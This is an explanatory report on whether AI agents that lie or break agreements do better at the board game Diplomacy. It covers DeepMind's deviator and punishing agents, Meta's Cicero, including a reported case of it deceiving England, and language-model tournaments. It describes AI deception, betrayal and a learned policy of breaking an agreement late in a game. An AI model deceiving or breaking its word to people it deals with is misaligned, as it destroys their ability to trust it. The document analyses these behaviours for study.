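# Whether deceptive language-model agents outperform honest ones in Diplomacy tournaments

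## How Diplomacy is played and what counts as lying in it

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Each player runs one country, or power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Players draw their countries at random, and chance plays no part after that. Before every turn the players negotiate, privately or openly, and nothing they say is binding. No power starts out strong enough to eliminate another by itself, so everyone needs allies. But only one player can win outright, so alliances tend to end badly for at least one member.

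Since 2022 researchers have used the game to test whether artificial players do better by deceiving. The best-known claim that they do comes from the media company Every, which in June 2025 had commercial language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) play one another. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the models that did best had learned to lie, deceive and betray. To test that claim, researchers must define lying and success, and they have defined both in different ways.

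### The board and the orders

The official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), marks 34 provinces on the map as supply centres. Each centre supports one unit, either an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centres and each of the other six powers with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A power that holds 18 centres at the end of an autumn turn wins.

A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. In each, players first negotiate, for 30 minutes in the first turn of the game and 15 minutes in later ones. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so players can check whether an ally kept its word only after their own orders are final. After the autumn turn they count centres. A power that has gained centres may build units, and a power that has lost them must remove units.

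A unit can do one of four things:

- **Hold:** it stays where it is.
- **Move:** it tries to enter a neighbouring province, which amounts to an attack if another unit is there.
- **Support:** it gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's move or defence.
- **Convoy:** a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another, as when a fleet in the North Sea takes an army from London to Norway.

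A unit may support or convoy another player's units as well as its own.

Every unit has a strength of one, a province has room for only one unit, and a tie changes nothing. If a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy, it is one against one and neither army moves. If a second French army in Gascony supports the attack, it is two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. But Germany can support Burgundy from Munich, which makes it two against two, and then France needs a third unit. A power with three or four units and several neighbours seldom has one to spare, so it asks another player for support.

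Now suppose the army in Gascony is English, and England has promised to support the French attack. An Italian army stands in Piedmont, next to Marseilles. France orders its army from Marseilles to Burgundy, but England supports the Italian army into Marseilles instead. The French attack fails, one against one, and the French army, still in Marseilles, is outnumbered two to one. France loses the province and, if this is an autumn turn, a supply centre. England's false promise harmed France by leading it to write the wrong orders. A more suspicious France would have kept the army in Marseilles and supported it from Spain, and the Italian attack would have failed.

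*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting deception in the game, opens with a similar case. Italy told France that its army in Tyrolia would move to Munich. France believed it, and lost first Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. If France had seen through the message, it could have defended Burgundy and would not have had to disband an army.

Language models play by the same rules through a harness, software that turns the board into text, passes messages and collects orders. In the harness that Every used, each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, privately or to everyone.

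### Lies, broken promises, betrayals and silence

Lies, broken promises and betrayals are different things, though reports on these games tend to use the terms interchangeably. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes or intends when making it. A broken promise is a commitment that the speaker's orders do not carry out, whatever the speaker intended. A betrayal, which players call a stab, is deliberately attacking or deserting a player after promising not to. Keeping quiet about one's plans does not count as any of the three.

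In an invented example, an English fleet is in the English Channel, next to Brest, a French supply centre that France has left empty. Any of the following could happen in a single autumn turn.

| England's message to France | England's intention when speaking | England's order | Lie? | Broken promise? | Betrayal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't enter Brest." | To take Brest | Fleet moves to Brest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
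| "I won't enter Brest." | To stay out; it changes its mind afterwards | Fleet moves to Brest | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll support your army into Belgium." | To give the support | Fleet supports the wrong army, by a slip | No | Yes | No |
| "Germany asked me to attack you." (Germany did not.) | To frighten France into an alliance | Fleet holds | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing about Brest | To take Brest | Fleet moves to Brest | No | No | No |

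The second row describes a betrayal without a lie. This is probably rarer than it looks, because players negotiate every turn and a nervous neighbour will ask again. A player that has changed its mind by then must lie, dodge the question or reveal its new plan.

Lies that promise nothing, as in the fourth row, are common among human players. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted 842 lies among 17,289 messages from twelve games in which players had marked their own messages as true or false. Only 286 of the lies contained words for moves, such as "support" or "attack". The others included false excuses, such as one player's claim to be inexperienced and another's claim to have entered some orders and forgotten to change them. Sorting by keyword is crude, and some of these other lies surely concerned promises too, but checking only promises against orders will still miss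 many lies.

The same collection includes a borderline case between lying and silence. One player wrote "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about" and marked it as a lie, presumably having already decided. Declining to answer would have been silence. Some top players deliberately mislead others without ever saying anything outright untrue, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024).

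Intentions are hard to observe, so researchers mostly count broken promises. The 2024 paper counts a promise as broken if a player tells another that it will take an action and that action is not among the orders it finally submits. This definition doesn't require knowing what the player intended, but it also covers cases that few people would call dishonest. In one of the paper's examples, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark instead to defend against France, without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues still class this as deception, since England may act on a belief that is no longer true. That is reasonable for studying England's losses but less helpful for judging whether dishonesty benefits the player, because Germany was protecting itself from France and gained nothing from misleading England.

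Mistakes are a bigger problem with language models than with people. Under the official rules, a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by accident, and a unit given an illegal order holds. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found that the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders their models wrote. A model can therefore intend to keep a promise of support but break it by getting the order wrong. The paper counts failures to act as broken promises in its "betrayal rate", so that rate includes an unknown share of mistaken orders.

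A broken promise can also be mistaken for a lie. One Austrian player offered to support a neighbour into Kiel in return for help in Bulgaria, then didn't give that support. *Should I Trust You?* lists the message as a lie. But for that set of games, the reviewers had only the messages and the final orders, so they could tell that Austria broke its promise but not whether it meant to keep it when it wrote the message.

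Experimenters can get some evidence of whether a language model intended to break a promise by having it write down a private plan before it speaks. *When Agents Lie* (2026) did this in simpler repeated games and found that most broken commitments were premeditated. In the conditions where models broke their word most often, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which also used games other than Diplomacy, concluded instead that most of the models it tested chose the better payoff without recognising that they were breaking a promise. The two studies used different games and models, and asking for a plan may itself make a model consider its words and actions together. Without a record of what the model planned, it would therefore be rash to assume that a broken promise in Diplomacy was either a lie or an oversight.

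### What it means to do better

"Outperform" is also ambiguous, because a game of Diplomacy can end in several ways. The purest measure is the solo win, in which one power reaches 18 centres, and Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* name this as the object of the game. But many games end without one. In Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the only other ending is a draw by agreement, which all surviving players share equally, so a power with one centre gets as much as a power with seventeen. The 2023 edition adds endings after a fixed number of turns or hours, where the player with the most centres wins. A betrayal that takes a power from eight centres to ten could decide a game with such a limit but make no difference to the result of an agreed draw.

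Solo wins are also scarce. Seven equally good players can each expect to win at most one game in seven, or about three in twenty, and luck alone could easily make that one or five. Researchers who can run only a few dozen games therefore often count supply centres, which give some information about every player in every game. Others look at survival, though a loyal ally can survive to the end and still lose when its partner reaches 18 centres. Some combine several measures. Duffy and colleagues, for example, add up years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. A rating sums up a player's results over many games and adjusts them for the strength of the opposition. A habitual deceiver could correctly be ranked ahead on solo wins and behind on survival.

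We can't infer any of these from a high rate of broken promises alone. In one game in *When Agents Lie*, diners choose between a cheap and an expensive meal. Agents running on Llama, Meta's model, broke their commitments in 98.4% of trials and earned 2.99 on average, while agents running on OpenAI's GPT broke theirs in 96.7% and earned 2.00. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal, but nearly all then chose the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Their payoff came from the meals they chose, and their false announcements harmed no one.

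An experiment could test whether deception raises a player's score by having two equally skilled players play the same seat against the same opponents in separate games, with only one of them allowed to deceive.

The power a player is assigned strongly affects how well it does. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 180 games between copies of Cicero, a Diplomacy program built by Meta, in which only some copies could send messages. Playing France was worth 2.8 more supply centres than playing Russia, the median power. The most useful form of communication was worth 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero. If a deceptive model draws France more often than an honest one, that difference could outweigh any effect of its lies.

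It is fairly easy to hold seat and opponents constant. Duffy and colleagues did it by having each model they benchmarked play France against six copies of the same small model. Skill is harder to control because two models from different companies differ in how well they plan and write orders as well as in how truthful they are. If the less truthful one wins, either difference could be the reason. The obvious remedy is to use the same model twice, once with permission to deceive and once without it.

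Withholding permission to lie does not make a model honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested this in a game about sustainability in which agents announced their next action before taking it. Their actions did not match their announcements 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they had it, though some of these mismatches were harmless bluffs, such as threatening an attack and not carrying it out. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had the same problem with a bidding game. Explicit permission made agents deceive more without winning more, and some strong models won less often (66% of the time with permission, against 80% when the instructions did not mention deception). But the agents mostly deceived even without explicit permission, so the experiment did not compare deceptive players with honest ones. A fair test in Diplomacy needs an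 honest player, with each of its messages checked against its plans and orders.

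## DeepMind's 2022 experiment with agents that keep or break agreements

The closest thing to a fair test predates the language-model tournaments. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports many thousands of games between Diplomacy programs built at DeepMind, which differed in whether they kept their agreements.

These programs exchanged formal agreements about their next orders, which a computer can check. They were not language models and did not talk. This leaves out most of what people do in full-press Diplomacy, but it let the researchers control honesty directly. Two agents could have the same tactical skill and bargain in the same way, and differ only in what they did once they had a deal. Some earlier work on Diplomacy programs did not allow this comparison. *Agent Madoff* (2019), for example, describes a negotiator written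 for a framework in which players could not break a deal.

### How the agents choose orders and make deals

The negotiators extend silent players that Anthony, Eccles and colleagues trained for the no-press game in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). Each silent player has two neural networks. The policy network generates plausible orders for any position, and the value network estimates every power's chance of winning from there. Both learned first from human games and then from games between copies of the program.

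To choose its orders, an agent draws a batch of candidates from the policy network, along with several guesses at what the other six powers will do. It simulates only one turn for each combination and uses the value network to estimate its chance of winning from the resulting position. It then picks the candidate with the best average chance.

An agreement restricts the orders that each of two players may give on the next turn, and it lapses after that turn. In the paper's example, one player must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy. In return, the other must move its unit in Brest to Gascony. Kramár and colleagues tried two ways for players to reach agreements.

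Under the first protocol, Mutual Proposal, agents can propose only peace for one turn. Peace means not entering a province that the other player occupies, not entering or staying in a supply centre that the other player owns, and not helping anyone else to do so. Each agent decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the others, and a pair has an agreement if both propose it. To decide, the agent simulates the next turn many times with both sides free to do anything, then many times with both sides keeping the peace. It proposes peace if its average chance of winning is higher with peace.

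Under the second, the Propose-Choose protocol, each agent may send every other agent one offer, which lists the exact orders for all of both players' units. Each agent then picks one offer from those it has sent or received, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one. An agent can therefore have only one partner per turn, and if it asks for too much, the other side will pick someone else's offer.

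To find offers that both sides might pick, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that scores a deal by multiplying the two sides' gains over having no deal. The agents look for the deal with the highest score. Suppose England and France would each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal. An offer that raises England to 20% and France to 16% scores 5 × 1 = 5, while one that raises both to 18% scores 3 × 3 = 9. England would gain more from the first offer, but it proposes the second because France is more likely to pick it. Either country might also find a better deal with Germany, so the agents simulate rival bargains and adjust the no-deal figures to account for them.

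Kramár and colleagues first made all agreements binding and mixed one to six negotiators with silent agents. Over 10,000 games, negotiators won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents when they made peace agreements, and up to 2.49 times as often when their agreements specified exact orders. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators.

If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as one silent player, and every game has a winner, then each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent player 6.3%. An average player wins 14.3%, so the ratio is large mainly because the silent player wins far less often than average.

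### What breaking agreements is worth

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their agreements. They compared six kinds of negotiator:

| Agent | What it does with its own agreements | What it does after a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them all | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores them when choosing orders | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Carries on as before |
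| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them all | Makes no more agreements with that partner |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them all | Tries to lower that partner's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps them until a breach looks profitable and safe, then acts as a Conditional Deviator | Carries on as before |

The Simple Deviator makes a deal and then chooses its orders as though it had made none, so it may still keep the deal by accident. It also ignores its partner's commitment, so it doesn't use the deal to predict what the partner will do.

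The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, then compares the best orders it can find with the best orders that the agreement allows. If the first set gives it even a slightly higher chance of winning, it breaks the agreement. Such an agent can use a neighbour's promise of peace to work out which provinces it can safely leave empty while it attacks.

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators they played against, again over 10,000 games. A player that wins three times as often as each of its six opponents wins a third of all games. Simple Deviators also clearly beat the Baseline Negotiators. Presumably a player gains an advantage just by being free to choose any orders when its partner is not.

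This is strong evidence that breaking promises can help an agent win, since the winners and losers had the same networks and the same way of bargaining. But the Baseline Negotiator is extremely credulous as well as honest. Even if a neighbour breaks an agreement with it every turn, it trusts that neighbour's next promise as much as before. The experiment therefore measures the combined disadvantage of keeping one's word and always trusting others to keep theirs, and no competent human player is that trusting.

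It is also doubtful that the deviators lied. They propose and accept deals exactly as the Baseline Negotiators do, valuing each deal as if both sides would keep it, and check whether a breach would be better only after the deal is made. They don't, for example, propose peace to get a neighbour to leave a province empty. In this report's terms, the experiment concerns broken promises. A program that chose its promises to mislead might gain more than these agents did.

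### Refusing to deal, and punishing

The Binary Negotiator and the Sanctioning Agent are as honest as the Baseline Negotiator. They behave differently from it only after a partner breaks an agreement with them, and the change lasts for the rest of the game. Agents can't warn one another, so only the agent whose agreement was broken responds, and the others treat the deviator as before until it breaks an agreement with them too.

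The Binary Negotiator never makes another agreement with the deviator. The Sanctioning Agent goes further and changes what it is trying to achieve. Before the breach it chooses the orders that maximise its own chance of winning, V(own). Afterwards it maximises

V(own) − α × V(deviator),

where α sets how much weight it gives to harming the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1, so the agent will give up one percentage point of its own chance of winning to take more than one from the deviator.

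Suppose France has broken an agreement with England, and England is choosing between two sets of orders. The first would give England a 20% chance of winning and France a 30% chance. The second would give them 17% and 22%. A Baseline Negotiator would choose the first. A Sanctioning Agent subtracts France's chance from England's, so it scores the first at −10 and the second at −5. It would choose the second, which lowers England's chance by three percentage points and France's by eight.

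Refusing to deal with deviators and punishing them both worked, but punishment worked much better. Binary Negotiators sharply reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some mixes of players reversed it, though deviators could still have an advantage when few Binary Negotiators were in the game. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. The ratios between these win rates are charted for every mix of players but not given in the paper's text.

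The number of Sanctioning Agents probably matters because each one punishes only players that break agreements with it. A deviator facing one Sanctioning Agent makes one enemy and can go on cheating the other players. If all six opponents are Sanctioning Agents, all six will soon give up some of their own prospects to stop the deviator.

An agent that punishes deviators plays exactly like a Baseline Negotiator if it never meets one, so in that case its readiness to punish doesn't reduce its wins. Once partners start breaking agreements, punishing them makes the agent win less often, and the drop is larger when many partners deviate. The main article describes this drop but doesn't quantify it.

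In the invented example, England and France lose eleven points in total, and the other five players gain those points without doing anything. Each player would therefore rather let someone else do the punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which had language models play a public goods game, calls this a second-order dilemma, because punishment can help the group cooperate but leaves the punisher worse off.

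Kramár and colleagues looked at whether Sanctioning Agents would do better if they stopped punishing or started breaking agreements. They concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, meaning that an individual agent could still gain a little by changing its behaviour. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, add that such incentives can gradually erode cooperation, and that preventing this may require repeated games or a reputation system.

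A less rigid punisher might also lose less by punishing. Sanctioning Agents give punishment the same weight after every breach, large or small, and never relent. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) designed learning agents for other games that punish with a varying probability and in proportion to the offence, because persistent punishment can harm the punisher. They report more cooperation than with earlier methods. Diplomacy may be harder for such agents, since forgiving a small breach may invite a large one.

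### Deviators that learn when to deviate

The Conditional Deviator is a crude opponent for a Sanctioning Agent. It breaks an agreement for the slightest gain, often early in the game, and the Sanctioning Agent then treats it as an enemy for the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built the Learned Deviator, which keeps every agreement until two conditions are both met.

The first condition is that the deviator's immediate gain in its chance of winning is above a threshold. The second is that a measure of how badly others could hurt the deviator is below another threshold. This measure is the smaller of two numbers: the winning chance of the deviator's strongest current partner, and the combined winning chance of everyone except that partner and the deviator. The first number is low when all the deviator's partners are weak. The second is low when one partner is so dominant that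 the other players have little chance of winning. Such a partner has reason to attack the deviator anyway, so angering it adds little risk.

The researchers searched for the best pair of thresholds by having one Learned Deviator play six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each pair they tried. The results for the best pairs were:

| | Peace agreements | Exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
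| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Against opponents who punish breaches, the best policy the search found was to keep almost every agreement and break one near the end. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes do the same. The agent won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but the breach may not have caused those wins. The agent waited for a large gain and weak opposition, so it was probably ahead already.

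The remaining advantage is very small and may not exist. By a rough calculation, if each player wins about one game in seven, chance alone could shift the ratio of win rates by nearly 3% either way over 40,000 games. Picking the best of many threshold pairs also favours one that did well by chance. However, the Learned Deviator could adjust only two numbers, and after its first breach it reverted to breaking agreements for any gain. A more flexible deviator might find more opportunities.

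### How much of this applies to language models

Language-model agents should have the same basic vulnerability, because a player that knows what its neighbour will do, and doesn't limit its own orders in return, has an advantage whether the promise came in code or in English. The difference between honesty and credulity should also carry over. A language model that tells the truth but checks its neighbours' orders each turn resembles a Binary Negotiator, and DeepMind's results give no reason to expect it to do as badly as a Baseline Negotiator. If a truthful model loses a tournament, the loss alone doesn't show whether the cause was keeping its own promises or continuing to believe other players.

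The defence is less certain to carry over to language models, because it depends on recognising a breach. DeepMind's agents recognise every breach because each agreement specifies a set of permitted orders and everyone sees all the orders after each turn. An English promise such as "I'll help you in the north" doesn't specify which orders would break it. Language models can also describe moves as cooperation when the game's rules don't. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had models play repeated games with a cooperative and an uncooperative option, and one Claude agent described both players choosing the uncooperative option as cooperation. A partner that accepted this description would see no breach to punish.

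DeepMind's agents could neither tell nor be fooled by lies that don't involve a promise, such as a false report of what Germany has been saying. Wongkamjan and colleagues observe that deception in Diplomacy has to go undetected to succeed. A DeepMind agent that breaks an agreement only has to go undetected until the orders are revealed a moment later, while a false report about Germany might go undetected for several game years.

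The opposite problem is punishing players who broke an agreement by mistake. DeepMind's agents choose only among legal orders, so they never break an agreement by writing an invalid one. Duffy and colleagues found that language models do write invalid orders. Models also sometimes make promises they can't keep, the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026). In Diplomacy, a model might promise support from a fleet that can't reach the province. Suppose a well-meaning model fails to carry out one promise in ten by mistake. After ten promises to the same neighbour, it has about a 65% chance of having broken at least one. If that neighbour punished like a Sanctioning Agent, the two would probably be enemies for the rest of the game, though neither intended any harm.

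Even a model that recognises a breach may not punish it. Language models can punish when instructed to. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents assigned a punishing strategy reliably identified and punished those who failed to cooperate. They seem less inclined to punish without instruction. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs and never proposed that members should pay to punish one another. They suggested penalties for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose, and Diplomacy has neither. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), giving agents the option of costly punishment in a game of shared contributions did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. These games are simpler than Diplomacy, where attacking a neighbour who has just attacked you is often good tactics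 anyway. Still, a table of language models may not deter deviators as six Sanctioning Agents did.

DeepMind's Conditional Deviator takes every profitable breach it finds. The nine language models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* were more selective, even though they faced no penalty and no later rounds. On average, they took 72.9% of the breaches that would benefit them without hurting the group, but only 38.4% of those that would benefit them at the group's expense. In a contest for a single win, most breaches are of the second kind. A language model with a reputation for treachery may therefore pass up many betrayals that a Conditional Deviator would make.

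A language model may also choose worse moments to break agreements. The Learned Deviator learned to wait through a search over tens of thousands of games against one known type of opponent. Without such practice, a language model entering a tournament has to work out from the rules and the conversation whether its neighbours will retaliate and how much they could hurt it.

Experimenters could remove the ambiguity by having the language models sign checkable agreements alongside their ordinary messages. *CoopEval* (2026) does something similar in simpler games, where each agent drafts a contract and the group votes on which to adopt. In Diplomacy, players would still have to be able to break these agreements, and the harness would report each breach to the wronged player. If deviators still did well, it would more likely be because the other models were reluctant to punish them than because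 they failed to notice.

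## Cicero, a language-model player built to say what it intended

In November 2022 Meta's researchers presented Cicero, which negotiates in ordinary English, whereas DeepMind's agents could make deals but not talk. They designed Cicero to be mostly truthful, and it outscored most of the people it played. Critics later read its games and found what they called premeditated deception. Meta built Cicero only for Diplomacy, unlike the general-purpose models that now play the game without special training.

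### How a plan becomes a message

Cicero has a planning module that chooses orders and a language model that writes messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*). The researchers trained the language model on text from the internet, then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games people had played on the website webDiplomacy.

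Cicero's planning module picks an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and the language model writes a message to match. When Cicero played England and planned to convoy an army to Belgium, it asked France for support. When it planned to land in Norway instead, it asked Russia whether an English army there would be a problem.

To learn this, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents. Human games provide messages and final orders, but the two often don't match because people lie and change their minds. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same team's solution. The team trained another model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. A turn looked dishonest if the other player seemed likely to open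 the next one with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". This model then labelled every message with the orders it implied, as though both players had agreed to them and stopped talking. The language model therefore learned to pair each message with those orders, even if its writer was lying. Given Cicero's real plan, it should write what a sincere player with that plan would write.

The planning module starts by predicting what the other players will do. It assumes that each of them maximises

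expected score − λ × D,

where D measures how far the player's choices depart from typical human play (technically, a Kullback–Leibler divergence) and λ sets how much that matters. The model of typical play takes the conversation into account, so a promise makes the promised orders more likely. But if breaking the promise would gain the player a lot, the prediction shifts towards a breach. Cicero can thus allow for deceit without classifying any message as a lie.

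For itself, Cicero chooses the orders that maximise

expected score + 0.003 × ln(p),

where p is the probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversation. Say Cicero has promised France to stay out of Brest, and the model considers staying out 30 times as likely as attacking. The second term then favours staying out by 0.003 × ln(30), or about 0.01. Cicero will attack if that raises its expected score by more than about one percentage point, when an average player scores 14.3%. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator would attack for any gain at all, so Cicero is only a little more faithful.

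Before sending a message, Cicero runs it through several filters. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, since these probably contradict the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, this filter caught 65% of the contradictions, but there were only 20.

Telling the truth to a player you are about to attack is bad strategy, so Cicero also filters out messages that would hurt its prospects. In sensitive situations it drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would react to each, and discards the three that would make its planned orders least valuable. This tends to remove messages that warn of an attack. The remaining messages may be honest ones about something else, but a false reassurance would also tend to pass the filter.

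### Why Cicero can still break its word

Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. It might tell France that it will stay out of Brest, and plan to do so, then switch to attacking after a message from Germany. Nothing requires it to warn France. If it attacks, it has broken a promise and betrayed France, but it hasn't lied, because its message was truthful when sent.

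Cicero's promises about later turns are an even weaker guide to what it will do. To save time, the planning module chooses orders only for the current turn, and the intent's orders for the next turn come from a model that predicts human play. If Cicero promises in spring to support Germany in the autumn, the promise reflects what a person might plausibly plan, and Cicero hasn't yet planned the move itself.

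### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online webDiplomacy league between August and October 2022. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn, and the 82 opponents did not know that one player was a program. Games ended after 1908, the eighth game year, unless someone won outright first. An outright winner scored 100%; otherwise, players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. If four survivors held 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the leader would score 44% and the last-placed survivor 5%.

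Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. It ranked 10th among all 83 players, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game.

These results are strong, and over 40 games they are unlikely to be luck. But the games were very fast, and Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero because players then discuss their plans in more detail.

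### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta also promoted Cicero's "honesty as a tactic" on its website. But Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through records of its games and concluded in *AI Deception* that Cicero was "an expert liar".

In their main example, Cicero played France against human players:

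1. Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea, at England's expense.
2. Cicero told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

The second message was a lie if Cicero sent it while still planning to help with the invasion. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. This argument is good but not conclusive. Cicero could have dropped the attack while talking to England and taken it up again while talking to Germany. The team also ran each conversation on a separate machine for speed, so a message to one player could be slightly out of date with what another player had just said. And if the promise to England was about a later turn, Cicero had no real plan that the promise could contradict.

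Still, the simplest explanation is that Cicero planned to attack all along and lied about it, because the language model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan and the filter failed to block it.

"Premeditated" is harder to justify. It suggests that Cicero made the false promise as a step in its plan, but the planning module chooses orders, not messages. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not model how a conversation might affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game. The closest it came to scheming was discarding messages that would have put the recipient on guard. So the lie was probably an error that happened to fit its plan.

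The other examples are evidence of broken promises and betrayal, but not necessarily of lying. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Both fit a program that makes promises sincerely and then replans. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. That may not have been the real reason, since its intents contain only orders, not the planning module's reasons for choosing them.

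Cicero also explained a ten-minute technical failure by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but the language model was probably just imitating human players. Brown and colleagues mention that Cicero tended to invent details about its personal life, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

Park and colleagues are right that "largely honest" did not mean other players could rely on Cicero's promises. They also say that repeated deception helped it win the game with the North Sea attack, in which it finished with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up. That may be true, but Cicero won many games, and a few chosen examples don't show how often it deceived people or how well it would have done without deception.

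### How often Cicero and people break promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports on 24 games organised by Wongkamjan and colleagues. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. Games usually lasted fourteen movement turns, or seven game years, with ten minutes for each turn. The people knew they were playing against a program and marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral.

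The researchers used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the final orders:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Apparent broken promises | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Each Cicero broke nearly as many promises per game as each person did, about 1.3 compared with 1.4. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, and people did break more promises per message. But Cicero's per-message rate is lower partly because it writes about twice as many messages per game, many of which promise nothing.

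The software was also unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample, only 51% of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It could not detect a broken alliance unless someone had promised a specific move. Because Cicero and people write differently, these errors may not affect them equally.

The human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies. Of these, 273 went to Cicero and 45 to other people. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to one another. Cicero did not mark its messages, so we can compare how often Cicero and people broke promises, but not how often they lied.

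The rate was similar in slower games without Cicero, some of which lasted a month. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected the human games mentioned earlier for *It Takes Two to Lie*, and players marked close to 5% of their own messages as lies. A player can be truthful in most messages and still tell a decisive lie.

### What won the games

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised. Cicero had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. Comparing Cicero with people playing the same country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. For Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. They were almost equal for Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully, at 4.1 and 3.9.

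Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Cicero's success to strategy rather than communication, partly because Cicero was not very persuasive. They asked people to enter their intended orders before each negotiation, and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient then adopted a suggested move that was not in those orders. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts.

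The other reason is that, in the 180 games between copies of Cicero described earlier, copies that negotiated sensibly did hardly better than copies that sent random messages from old games. But Cicero may be unusually hard to persuade, since people succeeded in only 8.6% of their attempts, so talking could matter more against opponents who are easier to influence.

To test this, Brown and colleagues removed parts of Cicero and had each version play simulated games against six identical opponents. The opponents were either full copies of Cicero or "imitation agents", which copy how people play and talk but do not plan. A player as good as its opponents would score 14.3%.

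| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Messages written without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not given |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Judges positions using human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Strategy clearly matters, since Cicero's score against full copies of itself fell from 14.3% to 8.2% when it judged positions without what it had learned from self-play. Communication also matters, and more than the 180 games suggest, since a silent Cicero lost more than half its score against imitation agents.

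The version without intents comes closest to a test of honesty because its messages no longer depended on its plans. It did about as well against full copies of Cicero and slightly better against imitation agents. So in these simulations, Cicero's efforts to say what it intended had no clear effect on its performance.

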